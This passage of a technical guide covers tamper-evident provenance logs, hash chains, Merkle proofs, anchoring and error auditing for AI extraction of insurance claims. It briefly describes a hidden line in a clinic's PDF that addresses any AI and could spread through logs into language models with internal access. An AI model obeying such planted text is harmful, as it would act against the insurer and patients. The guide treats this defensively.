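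The shared part of every event has fields for the system, the actor, the time, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment involved, but none for a document or a database value. An insurer would have to add those in an extension, which the design allows. The researchers also built a small open-source Python library to show that the approach is practical. For each call to a deployed model, its logging add-on records digests of the request and the response, plus an optional short preview. That suits monitoring, but a digest can only be used to confirm an output that somebody still has, not to recover a lost one.

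A log of how each value was produced shows the order of events but not their causes. If errors rise after a prompt change, a person still has to find out whether the prompt was responsible.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use. Ojewale and colleagues summarise the article as requiring automatic logs that let regulators verify whether a system worked as intended, but its text is less specific about content and lists particular entries only for remote biometric identification. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets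 the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

Many extraction systems fall outside these rules. The Act's high-risk list includes recruitment and, for life and health insurance, risk assessment and pricing. It does not include paying private insurance claims as such. Even within the listed areas, the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, and its recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people. A program that copies job titles out of CVs might therefore be exempt, but it would not be if it also scored the applicants.

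When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A company should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on either date.

US drug regulation has had a rule on audit trails since 1997. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep under the Food and Drug Administration's requirements. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of the operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete such records. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and make it available to the agency. These requirements are close to the ICH guideline's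 requirements for clinical trials, but they would not apply to a European insurer's claims.

Neither text mentions prompt versions, digests, raw model output or links to source passages. A company that has to comply with Part 11 needs the time-stamped history of changes, which the versioned rows for claim 1042 largely provide. The rest of the extraction event is good design for practical reasons. For the same reasons, it makes more sense to keep the log for as long as a patient can dispute the claim than for only six months. The insurer extracted the date on 8 April and corrected it on 2 September, which a six-month log would just have covered. If the patient had complained in November, the extraction entries would have been gone.

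### Private and hostile text in the log

Logging can copy sensitive text to places nobody intended. If a program logs each full request, the psychiatric report in claim 1042 ends up in a system that developers search every day. Error messages can copy smaller pieces of text. For example, a message that says "not a valid date" and then quotes the rejected value may include a sentence about a diagnosis. A file name can also reveal as much as the file's contents. HL7 warns that stored prompts may contain patient data and need protection.

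The white line can spread the same way. If the insurer had not excluded it and the model had copied it into its output, a log containing that output would also contain the line, and deleting it from the notes field would not remove it from the log. Companies increasingly use language models to read logs and explain failures, so a sentence in the clinic's PDF addressed to any AI would reach a model with access to the insurer's internal systems.

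The event for claim 1042 avoids most of this because it contains only identifiers, digests, times, settings and codes. The text stays in the storage layers, where the insurer can restrict access. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a similar split for monitoring, in which the main log holds digests, redacted summaries and pointers to fuller records kept under stricter control. Their schema also has a free-form "details" field, which an insurer should replace with fixed codes wherever possible. Summaries also need care because a model that summarises a hostile document may repeat its wording.

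Digests don't hide short values. A century has about 36,500 dates, so a program can compute the digest of every possible date of birth in well under a second and find the match. The insurer should take digests of whole files and requests, not single fields.

This separation also makes it easier to erase a patient's data. The insurer can delete the original, the extracted text and the raw output, and the log will still show that an extraction ran on 8 April with a particular model and prompt. The remaining identifiers may count as personal data if another table connects them to the patient, so the insurer has to remove that connection too.

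## Using hashes to detect changes to files and logs

The provenance log shows that the month-first rule produced the wrong date in claim 1042, but only if nobody has edited the log since April. Whoever put that rule into production has a motive to edit the log, and an ordinary database row keeps no record of its earlier contents. Hash functions make such edits detectable.

### What a hash function does

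A hash function computes the digests in the provenance log. SHA-256, the most common choice, produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is a one-line email or a thousand-page report. The same input always gives the same digest. Changing the total on the invoice from 1.234,50 to 1.234,60 changes about half the bits of the digest, so two different digests don't show how similar their files are.

A cryptographic hash function must also withstand people who are trying to cheat:

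| Property | What nobody can feasibly do | In claim 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Find an input that gives a known digest | Reconstruct the psychiatric report from its digest |
| Second-preimage resistance | Find another input with the same digest as a given file | Replace the stored invoice with a false one unnoticed |
| Collision resistance | Find any two inputs with the same digest | Prepare two invoices, send one and later present the other |

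Collisions are the easiest of the three to find because the attacker chooses both files. By brute force, finding a collision in SHA-256 takes about 2^128 attempts, and either of the other attacks takes about 2^256. Neither is feasible. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDFs with the same digest under the older function SHA-1, so an archive of invoices shouldn't rely on SHA-1.

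### Naming a file by its digest

In content addressing, a file's digest is also its name. The intake program computes H(invoice) and saves the PDF under that name. Any program that later opens the file recomputes the digest and compares it with the name. A mismatch means the file has changed.

If the clinic sends exactly the same PDF twice, both copies get the same name, so the insurer notices the duplicate and stores only one copy. If the clinic exports the invoice again, the new PDF will probably contain a new creation time and so get a different name, even though it looks the same.

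PunkGo, a logging program that Zhang (2026) describes in *Right to History*, uses names of this kind to refer to the inputs and outputs of AI agents. It checks that a name has the right format but not that the file exists, so the insurer's program should save the file before it logs the name.

Each layer of the store needs its own digests:

| Layer | What to hash |
|---|---|
| Original | The whole email as received, and each attachment after decoding |
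| Page image | The image file |
| Extracted text | The stored bytes, with spaces and line breaks unchanged |
| Raw model output | The complete reply, before any code parses it |
| Verbatim and normalised values | The whole row, including the rule |
| Human correction | The whole row, including the pointer to the value it replaces |
| Provenance log | Each whole event |

Attachments need separate digests because email carries them as encoded text, so the PDF a clerk opens has different bytes from the same PDF inside the email. Hashing whole rows instead of single fields also helps protect short values, which a program could otherwise guess from their hashes.

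### One JSON record, two digests

Rows and events usually travel as JSON, which allows several spellings of the same record:

```json
{"total":"1234.50","currency":"EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","total":"1234.50"}
```

Any program that reads these lines gets the same two fields, but the bytes are in a different order, so the digests differ. This can easily happen by accident. For example, the PostgreSQL database doesn't preserve key order in its "jsonb" format. If the insurer hashes a record before saving it and again after reading it back, the check may report tampering where there was none.

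RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, solves this with a canonical form, a single permitted way to write each record. It removes spaces between elements, sorts the keys, and specifies how to write numbers and special characters. Both lines above become the second one. Lists keep their order because it can matter.

The specification treats every number as a double-precision value, which is exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 quadrillion (2^53), so a long account number could lose digits. Storing amounts and account numbers as text, as in the example, is safer. The canonical form also keeps different encodings of the same letter, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as "e" plus an accent look the same but give different digests.

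Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use deterministic CBOR, a binary format, instead of JSON. They list differences in how accented letters are encoded among the problems this removes, but the CBOR standard doesn't convert one encoding of "é" into the other either.

### Chaining the events of claim 1042

If the log stores a separate digest beside each event, an employee with write access can change an event and replace its digest too. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous digest in each new one:

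h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th event in canonical form, and || joins two strings of bytes. The first event has no predecessor, so h_0 is a fixed value such as 32 zero bytes. For claim 1042, the chain might cover eight events:

| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| e_1 | The intake program saved the originals |
| e_2 | The parser produced the extracted text |
| e_3 | Clerk 17 excluded the hidden line |
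| e_4 | The model extracted the fields |
| e_5 | The normalising code applied the month-first rule |
| e_6 | The payment system rejected the claim |
| e_7 | Clerk 17 corrected the date |
| e_8 | The payment system paid the claim |

Suppose that in October an employee changes e_5 to make another team appear responsible for the rule. The altered event is e_5*, and an auditor now recomputes the chain from the start:

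| What the employee replaced | Where verification fails |
|---|---|
| e_5 | Event 5, because H(h_4 \|\| e_5*) differs from the stored h_5 |
| e_5 and h_5 | Event 6, because H(h_5* \|\| e_6) differs from the stored h_6 |
| e_5 and h_5 to h_7 | Event 8, because H(h_7* \|\| e_8) differs from the stored h_8 |
| e_5 and h_5 to h_8 | Nowhere |

Anyone can compute SHA-256 because it needs no secret key. An administrator who can write to the whole log can therefore alter an entry and recompute every digest from that point on, which leaves the chain consistent.

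### Keeping a digest outside the insurer

The remedy is anchoring, which means giving the latest digest to someone outside the insurer. If an external auditor received h_5 on the evening of 8 April, the rewritten chain will not match that digest, and the insurer's administrator can't change the auditor's copy.

An anchor covers only events that were already in the log when the insurer sent it. With one anchor each evening, an administrator has until then to rewrite the day's events. Deleting e_8 before the anchor is sent would also go unnoticed, because the first seven events form a valid chain on their own.

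The digest could go to the auditor's mailbox, a timestamping service that signs it together with the time, a shared public log, or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed in advance whom to trust. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile for parties with no such agreement. The insurer and the patient could probably both accept a timestamping service that neither controls, so claim 1042 doesn't need a blockchain.

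### Proving one event with a Merkle tree

An anchored chain is awkward for checking a single event. To connect e_5 to the latest digest, the auditor needs e_5 and every later event. In a log shared by all claims, most of those events concern other patients.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. For each event, the program computes a leaf L_i = H(0 || e_i). It then computes a digest of each pair of neighbours, H(1 || left || right), and repeats this until only the root R is left:

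```
                    R
           /                 \
         N14                 N58
       /     \             /     \
     N12     N34         N56     N78
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   L1  L2  L3  L4      L5  L6  L7  L8
```

To prove that e_5 is in the log, the insurer hands over the event and three digests, L6, N78 and N14. The auditor computes:

```
L5  = H(0 || e_5)
N56 = H(1 || L5  || L6)
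N58 = H(1 || N56 || N78)
R   = H(1 || N14 || N58)
```

If the result matches the anchored root, e_5 was among the events when the insurer anchored that root. This is called an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of events adds only one digest to the proof, so a million events need 20 digests (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The leading 0 and 1 are single bytes that mark leaves and pairs. They come from RFC 6962, the specification for public logs of website certificates. Without them, somebody could present a pair of digests from inside the tree as if it were an event.

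A tree also needs a rule for when the number of events isn't a power of two. Agent Flight Recorder repeats the last leaf to fill the gap. A log of three events then has the same root as a log of four in which the last event is entered twice, so a verifier should also check the number of events.

In a log of 10,000 events, PunkGo's measured proofs contain 14 digests and take up 448 bytes, which matches the theory. But the program loads every digest in the log to build a single proof. This took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 events, and a test with 100,000 events was impractical. An insurer with millions of events would need an implementation that reads only the digests needed for each proof.

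### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines all these parts in a log for AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as calling other software. The chain contains only short records with digests of the events' contents. The contents can stay encrypted elsewhere, so they can be erased without breaking the chain.

The program collects events into batches, called epochs, typically of 100. It builds a Merkle tree over each epoch t and joins the tree's root M_t to the result for the previous epoch:

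R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1))

A short program on a public blockchain then stores R_t and a pointer to the previous epoch. If somebody later deletes an entire epoch, the next one points to a missing root.

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured logs of 10,000 synthetic events on one computer:

| Logging method | Median time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
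| Structured events in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| The same with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| The same with Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| The same with anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

The system adds about 27 microseconds compared with plain JSON. The paper describes about 48 microseconds as the added time, but that is the total. The median also doesn't reflect the slow events. With anchoring, about one event in 100 takes 30 milliseconds because the program has to build the tree and sign a blockchain transaction. Even so, a million claims with eight events each would need less than an hour of computing and about 4 GB of storage.

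Anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The researchers measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network and assumed prices, so actual costs will vary. At the same prices, an insurer that anchored one root a night would pay about $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than a dollar on the cheaper network.

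The team also tampered with a log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because no later event contained that event's digest. Adding Merkle trees raised both detection rates to 100%. This holds only if the attacker leaves the sealed tree alone, since an administrator could rebuild a tree as easily as a chain.

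Only anchoring detected a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is valid on its own, so the insurer could show the auditor one account of the date error and the patient another.

### What PunkGo and VCT add

PunkGo's main addition is a single small, trusted program that controls what AI agents add to the log. Agents can't write to the log themselves and must submit each action to the program, which checks their permissions and appends the event. The program can also produce a consistency proof, a short list of digests showing that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. An auditor who kept the root from April could use such a proof in September to check that the insurer had only added events since then.

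PunkGo took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds per action, including the database write, and handled about 400 actions a second. That would be enough for 50 claims a second with eight events each. Zhang states that someone with full control of the computer can still rebuild the tree, so PunkGo needs outside anchoring too. By default, PunkGo does not record actions it refuses. An insurer should log those, since repeated attempts to change a clinic's bank account are a warning sign.

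*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers chatbot conversations, which branch when users edit old questions or ask for new answers. VCT makes each branch a hash chain, joins the ends of the branches in a Merkle tree for the conversation, and joins the conversations in another tree for the account. Claim 1042 branches in a similar way whenever a new parser version produces a second text from the same PDF.

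Both the user and the chatbot company sign the account's root, so neither can credibly deny having accepted it. The user's devices also compare their signed roots. If the company has shown two devices different histories, the signatures prove it. An insurer could similarly ask each clinic to sign the digests of its invoices, which would settle later disputes about which file the clinic sent.

VCT's hashes and signatures added 0.9% to storage when each exchange contained about 21 KB of text and file details. They took up three times as much space as the text when the exchanges used placeholder texts of about 41 bytes. Log events are usually short, so an insurer shouldn't expect overhead as low as 0.9% for its log.

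### What a valid digest leaves open

Hashing detects later changes to a value whether or not the value was correct when it was hashed. The row with the wrong treatment date had a valid digest from the start, and that digest would still be valid if nobody had noticed the mistake.

Hashing also doesn't show that a document is genuine. If a criminal changed the bank account number on the clinic's invoice before the email reached the insurer, the intake program would compute a correct digest of the forged invoice. A digital signature from the clinic would help the insurer detect the change, provided the insurer had obtained the clinic's public key through a separate, trustworthy channel.

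A log can also be incomplete from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder misses any action that bypasses it, and PunkGo records what an agent reports without checking what happened. The insurer can find some of these gaps by comparing independent counts. If the mail server accepted 5,212 claims in a week and the log has only 5,209 intake events, three claims are unaccounted for. The comparison is less useful if the same administrator controls both systems.

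### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. According to their statement, the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

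The best public clue is a passage from an NSA advisory, quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), in which the NSA asks organisations to list the algorithms they use for key exchange, signatures and certificates. Its examples include several elliptic curves, which are a common mathematical basis for digital signatures, but the passage doesn't mention any hash functions.

The cryptographer Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure because the NSA's earlier guidance already included the advisory's alternatives. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also infers that some curves are in doubt, and notes that the older RSA method is still acceptable with long enough keys. The same post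 says that a separate Anthropic result on lattice cryptography has little immediate practical relevance.

None of this points to a problem with SHA-256. A few days before the NSA's announcement, Cook (2026) explained in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that RSA and elliptic curves have a lot of mathematical structure that a discovery could exploit, while SHA-256 consists mostly of deliberate scrambling. That is a good reason for confidence in SHA-256, but it doesn't prove that SHA-256 is secure.

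The signatures on the digests are a more realistic concern. VCT signs its roots with Ed25519, which uses one of the curves Valsorda considers doubtful, and Agent Flight Recorder signs its anchors with another elliptic-curve method. An attacker who could forge these signatures could pass off a false root as the insurer's. A digest the auditor has held since April would still be good evidence, because it doesn't depend on a signature.

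### Labelling each digest with its algorithm

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. To change hash functions, the insurer needs to know which one produced each stored digest. The digest alone doesn't show this, because SHA-256 and the newer SHA3-256 both produce 32 bytes that look random. The insurer should store "sha256:" in front of each digest, as PunkGo does, and record the canonical form used for rows and events. The verifying program should accept only algorithms on an approved list, or an attacker could relabel a forged file with the name of a function that is already broken.

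If SHA-256 begins to weaken, the labels will show which digests need replacing. The insurer would then check each file against its old digest, compute a new one with a stronger function, and log and anchor both digests together. It has to do this before forgery becomes practical, because after that a substituted file could match the old SHA-256 digest, and the insurer could compute the new digest from the forgery.

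## Auditing records for errors and tracing errors to their cause

The treatment date in claim 1042 can be wrong even when every digest is valid. To find where the error began, a clerk compares each stored layer with the one before it and looks for the first pair that doesn't match.

### Finding the step that went wrong

| Layers compared | In claim 1042 | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
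| Page image and extracted text | Both have 03/04/2026 | The parser or OCR program misread the page |
| Extracted text and text sent to the model | Both have 03/04/2026 | A cleaning step changed or removed the date |
| Text sent and raw model output | Both have 03/04/2026 as the treatment date | The model miscopied the date or picked another one |
| Raw output and verbatim value | Both have 03/04/2026 | The code misread the model's answer |
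| Verbatim value and normalised value | 03/04/2026 became 2026-03-04 | The conversion rule is wrong |

The last pair always differs in form, so the clerk has to know that the clinic writes the day first to tell whether the dates match. The stored date should have been 2026-04-03, so the conversion rule is at fault. If that pair had matched too, the clinic would have written the wrong date.

The clerk should finish the list even after finding a mismatch, because a value can go wrong twice. If the OCR program misread 03/04 as 08/04 and the code then swapped day and month, fixing only the OCR error would leave the date wrong.

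Tracing reveals less about the cause of an error when the model's output doesn't match the text. *Improving Unstructured Data Quality via Updatable Extracted Views* (2025) notes that some rule-based extraction languages record each extracted item's position as a by-product, and that it is unclear how to guarantee this for language models. The clerk can see that the model returned the wrong date from a correct text, but has to rerun the extraction with a changed prompt or text to test any explanation.

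### Repairing the other affected records

The faulty rule has a name in every row it produced, so a query can find the dates that still depend on it:

```sql
SELECT v.claim, v.verbatim, v.normalised
FROM field_version v
WHERE v.rule = 'month-first 1'
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM field_version n
                  WHERE n.supersedes = v.id);
```

The last condition leaves out dates that somebody has already corrected, including the one in claim 1042. The repair then has four steps:

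1. Run the corrected rule on the stored verbatim values and put the results in a test table.
2. Check a sample of the dates that change and a sample of those that don't.
3. Add a new row for each changed date and log all the new rows under one repair number, so that the insurer can find them again if the repair was wrong too.
4. Find every decision that used an old date. A corrected row doesn't pay a patient whose claim the insurer rejected in April.

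If the fault lies in parser 4.2 or claims-prompt 12, the clerk searches the extraction events for that version instead. *TRACE-CTI* (2026), a system for tracking attack techniques extracted from security reports, supports similar searches by giving each combination of search method and model its own entry.

After a parser fault, the insurer can rerun the parser on the affected originals and call the model only for documents whose text has changed. A prompt fault costs more to fix because every document needs a new model call. The new prompt may also introduce errors into fields that were correct, so the insurer should replace only the fields that the fault affected and keep the clerks' corrections.

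### Estimating the error rate from a sample

This procedure starts from an error that somebody has noticed. To estimate how many others there are, the insurer can draw fields at random and check them against the page images. Suppose clerks check 400 fields and find six errors, or 1.5%. Another sample would probably give a slightly different figure, so the insurer needs a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small error rates:

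(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample (0.015), n is the number of fields checked (400), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 0.7% to 3.2%, or about 7,000 to 32,000 wrong values in a database with a million fields.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.3% to 2.7%. It fails when a sample has no errors, because it returns an interval from zero to zero.

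If an audit finds no errors in a sample of 300 fields, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 correct fields in a row is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. In general, n fields without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 fields without an error.

Field accuracy also makes whole records look better than they are. If a record has 20 fields and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the share of records with no error is:

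0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Errors tend to cluster, since one bad scan can spoil several fields. If every error fell in a different record, 80% of records would be fully correct, but the figure could reach 99% if the errors all fell in the same few records. Clustering also means that an auditor learns less about the whole database from 400 fields on 20 invoices than from one field on each of 400 invoices.

### Sampling the difficult documents separately

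Suppose 90,000 of the insurer's invoices are PDFs with a text layer and 10,000 are scans. A random sample of 400 invoices would contain only about 40 scans. In a stratified sample, the insurer divides the documents into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. It then weights each group's error rate by its share of all documents:

| Group | Share of invoices | Fields checked | Errors | Error rate |
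|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFs with text | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Scans | 10% | 200 | 12 | 6.0% |

The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6.0%, or 1.05%. Dividing 13 errors by 400 fields would give 3.25%, about three times as high. Other useful strata are field, clinic, parser version and payment size.

*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends a similar approach for medical guidelines, with human checks concentrated where the AI is known to be weakest. The groups thought to be easy still need some random checks, because clerks who see only the fields a model marked as uncertain can't discover how often its confident extractions are wrong.

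### Values that the model left out

An audit that samples only extracted values can't detect values that the model failed to extract. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* tested AI extraction for health-economic research and found that patient characteristics had the lowest average rate of incorrect values, 8.93%, compared with 25.37% for costs. They also had the highest rate of missing values, 17.86%. An audit of extracted values alone would have ranked patient characteristics as the most reliable type of data, although their overall accuracy of 67.32% was among the lowest.

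In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared extraction with and without AI on 9,341 data items from 63 medical studies. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. When a person checked a model's draft, 99.2% of the extracted values were right, but only 89.4% of the values that should have been found were captured. People working without AI did slightly worse, at 98.9% and 86.5%. The models were versions of Claude from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones would probably miss less.

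To find omissions, the insurer has to sample documents instead of extracted values. A clerk fills in the schema from the page images without seeing the stored record, and code compares the clerk's entries with that record. This takes longer per invoice than checking extracted values, but it can reveal that the parser dropped a footer with the bank account number, which checking extracted values cannot.

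### One set of answers and several datasets

Reasonable rules for turning a model's answers into data can change a dataset more than extraction errors do. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) studied 15,600 annual reports that US companies filed between 2000 and 2025. Four model configurations listed the economic shocks that had affected each company, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Gun then kept the answers fixed and varied the rules for turning them into data.

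The original acceptance rule rejected a model's whole answer if a single quote failed to match the report. For the chipmaker Skyworks Solutions, four of 32 quotes about general risks failed, so the code also discarded a list of shocks that had passed its own checks. When Gun accepted each list separately, the share of risk sections with a usable shock list from all four configurations rose from 77.6% to 98.6%. The strict rule had mostly removed older and longer sections, which biased the data towards recent years.

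Gun also varied which sections of the report counted, and whether to include a catch-all label for shocks not on the list. The effect was largest for Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model:

| Sections | Labels | Reports flagged for a shock | Difference in financial distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Named events | 33.7% | −3.0 points |
| Risk factors, business and management discussion | Named events | 45.6% | −2.1 points |
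| Risk factors | Named events and "other" | 69.0% | 0.0 points |
| All three | Named events and "other" | 89.4% | +5.3 points |

The last column compares flagged companies with the rest, after adjusting for industry, year and the length of the risk section. In all four configurations, companies that reported a shock looked less distressed than others under the narrowest rules and more distressed under the broadest, though the change was statistically detectable in only two. Gemma's result also became undetectable after Gun removed empty sections, adjusted for the length of the other sections and screened out doubtful "other" records, so it is weak evidence about the companies. It is much better evidence that an insurer should version these rules as carefully as its prompts. For instance, the program should not discard the total because of a failed quote in the notes field.

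### Models as auditors

Gun had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol judge samples of the records without telling them which rule had accepted each record. One audit compared 150 records that the looser acceptance rule had recovered with 150 that the strict rule had accepted. The other compared 200 records from the added sections with 200 from the risk section.

Between 25% and 44% of the records were fully valid, depending on the group and the judge. The quote supported the event in at least three-quarters of the records in each group, but many records had the wrong label or described a shock that hadn't yet affected the company. The audit's criteria were stricter than the original prompt, but judging the records by the prompt alone raised the share of correct records only from 36% to 45%.

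Neither judge detected a loss of full validity among the recovered or added records. A sizeable loss among the recovered records is still possible, because the first judge's estimate for them was 3.8 points worse, with an interval from 16.4 points worse to 9.1 points better.

The two judges gave the same verdict on 86% of the 700 records. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because both rejected most of what they saw. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

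κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Gun reports a respectable kappa of 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%, but didn't check the verdicts against human ones. In a separate test on 100 altered quotes, the two models agreed with each other 86 times, and two human readers agreed with each other 83 times. In six of the 86 cases where the models agreed, both readers chose the same different answer.

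In *DataRecycle*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on errors whose causes were known. DataRecycle collects figures from web pages into tables, and its auditing step gives each record a label that determines the repair. The program removes a figure for the wrong country, re-extracts a misread number, and asks the user about an ambiguous term such as "solar capacity". If the sources really disagree, it keeps both figures.

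The test had 547 records across 200 cases, and the researchers had planted errors in 200 of the records. Eleven models labelled between 91.0% and 98.2% of the records correctly. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, mislabelled ten. Skill at extraction was a poor predictor of skill at auditing. One Doubao model extracted only 80.5% of values correctly in another test but scored 98.0% as an auditor.

These scores are probably too optimistic for a claims database. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and both of Gun's judges also rejected all 90 records with planted defects. More than a third of DataRecycle's test records contained an error, and false alarms matter more when errors are rare, as with the detectors for hidden text. If 1.5% of the insurer's fields were wrong, a model that misjudged 2% of correct values and 2% of wrong ones would flag 197 correct values for every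 147 wrong ones. The test also didn't measure whether the models could find omissions, because it gave them existing records to judge.

### Errors that models share

Many pipelines send a document to several models and ask a person to look only when the answers differ. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, explains the weakness of this method with a short formula. For an amount, write each model's answer as the true value Y, plus an error c common to all the models, plus an error e of its own. The difference between models a and b is then:

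(Y + c + e_a) − (Y + c + e_b) = e_a − e_b

Measuring disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all share. If the parser misreads the total on an invoice as 1.284,50, any number of models can copy that figure and agree.

Gun tested this on the same annual reports. Four models looked for loan conditions with a stated threshold, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI then read a sample of the reports in full:

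| Answers from the four models | Reports read in full | Reports with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All no, because code had selected no text | 40 | 0 |
| All no, loan document attached | 60 | 11 |
| All no, no loan document | 120 | 5 |
| Mixed | 60 | 48 |
| All yes | 140 | 138 |

Unanimous "yes" answers were very reliable. After weighting the groups, Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong, with an interval from 2.5% to 9.2%. About one in eight reports with a threshold got a "no" from all four models. The group with no misses in 40 could still have a true miss rate of up to 8.5%. The 5% estimate depends on the definition, and falls to about 1% when only the plainest type of condition counts. Models also did the full readings, and may have missed some thresholds.

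All 16 misses in the sample came from rules that the four models shared. In five cases, the code had not sent them the relevant passage. In eight, the prompt did not cover that type of condition, and in two, the threshold was a formula that the code didn't count as a number. In the last case, all four models extracted the right condition from a sentence that ran across a page break. Their quotes left out the page number and header, so the quote check found no match and dropped all four answers. The database should record such a case as "failed" rather than "absent".

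Models can also share errors of judgement. Gun asked 12 other models a simpler question about 500 documents and compared their answers with those of a stronger model. The typical pair differed from the stronger model on the same document 5.5 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. If two models each got 2% of fields wrong, both would be wrong on 4 fields in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but on 22 if their errors coincided 5.5 times as often.

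Newer models have the same problem in medical research. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted data from orthopaedic studies. In about 16% of the fields for participant characteristics and surgical details, neither model was fully correct. The models often assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation, confusing the first surgery with a later revision.

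### Whether people check the evidence

Evidence links are useful only if reviewers read the evidence and act on it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this with 162 members of the public, who judged answers that AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a model's explanation of the answer. The last column of this table follows from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% were wrong:

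| Evidence | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Judged correctly | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The explanations made people faster and more trusting, and people who saw them missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups because people with explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers. The comparison is somewhat biased against explanations, since the prompt told the model to justify its answer even when the answer was wrong. For short answers such as a location, the type of evidence made no detectable difference to accuracy. The insurer's risk is therefore probably greater for a category such as "emergency treatment" than for a date.

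Showing people more detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit model-written texts about Mars missions. Their average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary source links and 3.68 with PaperTrail, which matches each claim to evidence and lists what the model left out. Yet they kept about as much of the model's text in both cases, with similarity scores of 0.73 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means no edits.

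Over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary links. The study measured how much they edited, not whether they fixed errors, so we can't tell how many errors they missed. It still suggests that evidence panels may not help an insurer whose clerks don't have time to read them.

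One remedy is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's, which reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For the invoice in claim 1042, the screen could show the image of the total beside an empty box. The clerk would type the amount, and code would compare it with the stored value. Checking every field this way would be too slow, but checking an audit sample is practical. At the speeds in the study by Irons and colleagues, 400 fields would take roughly three to five hours, depending on the evidence shown.

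### Combining clerks and models

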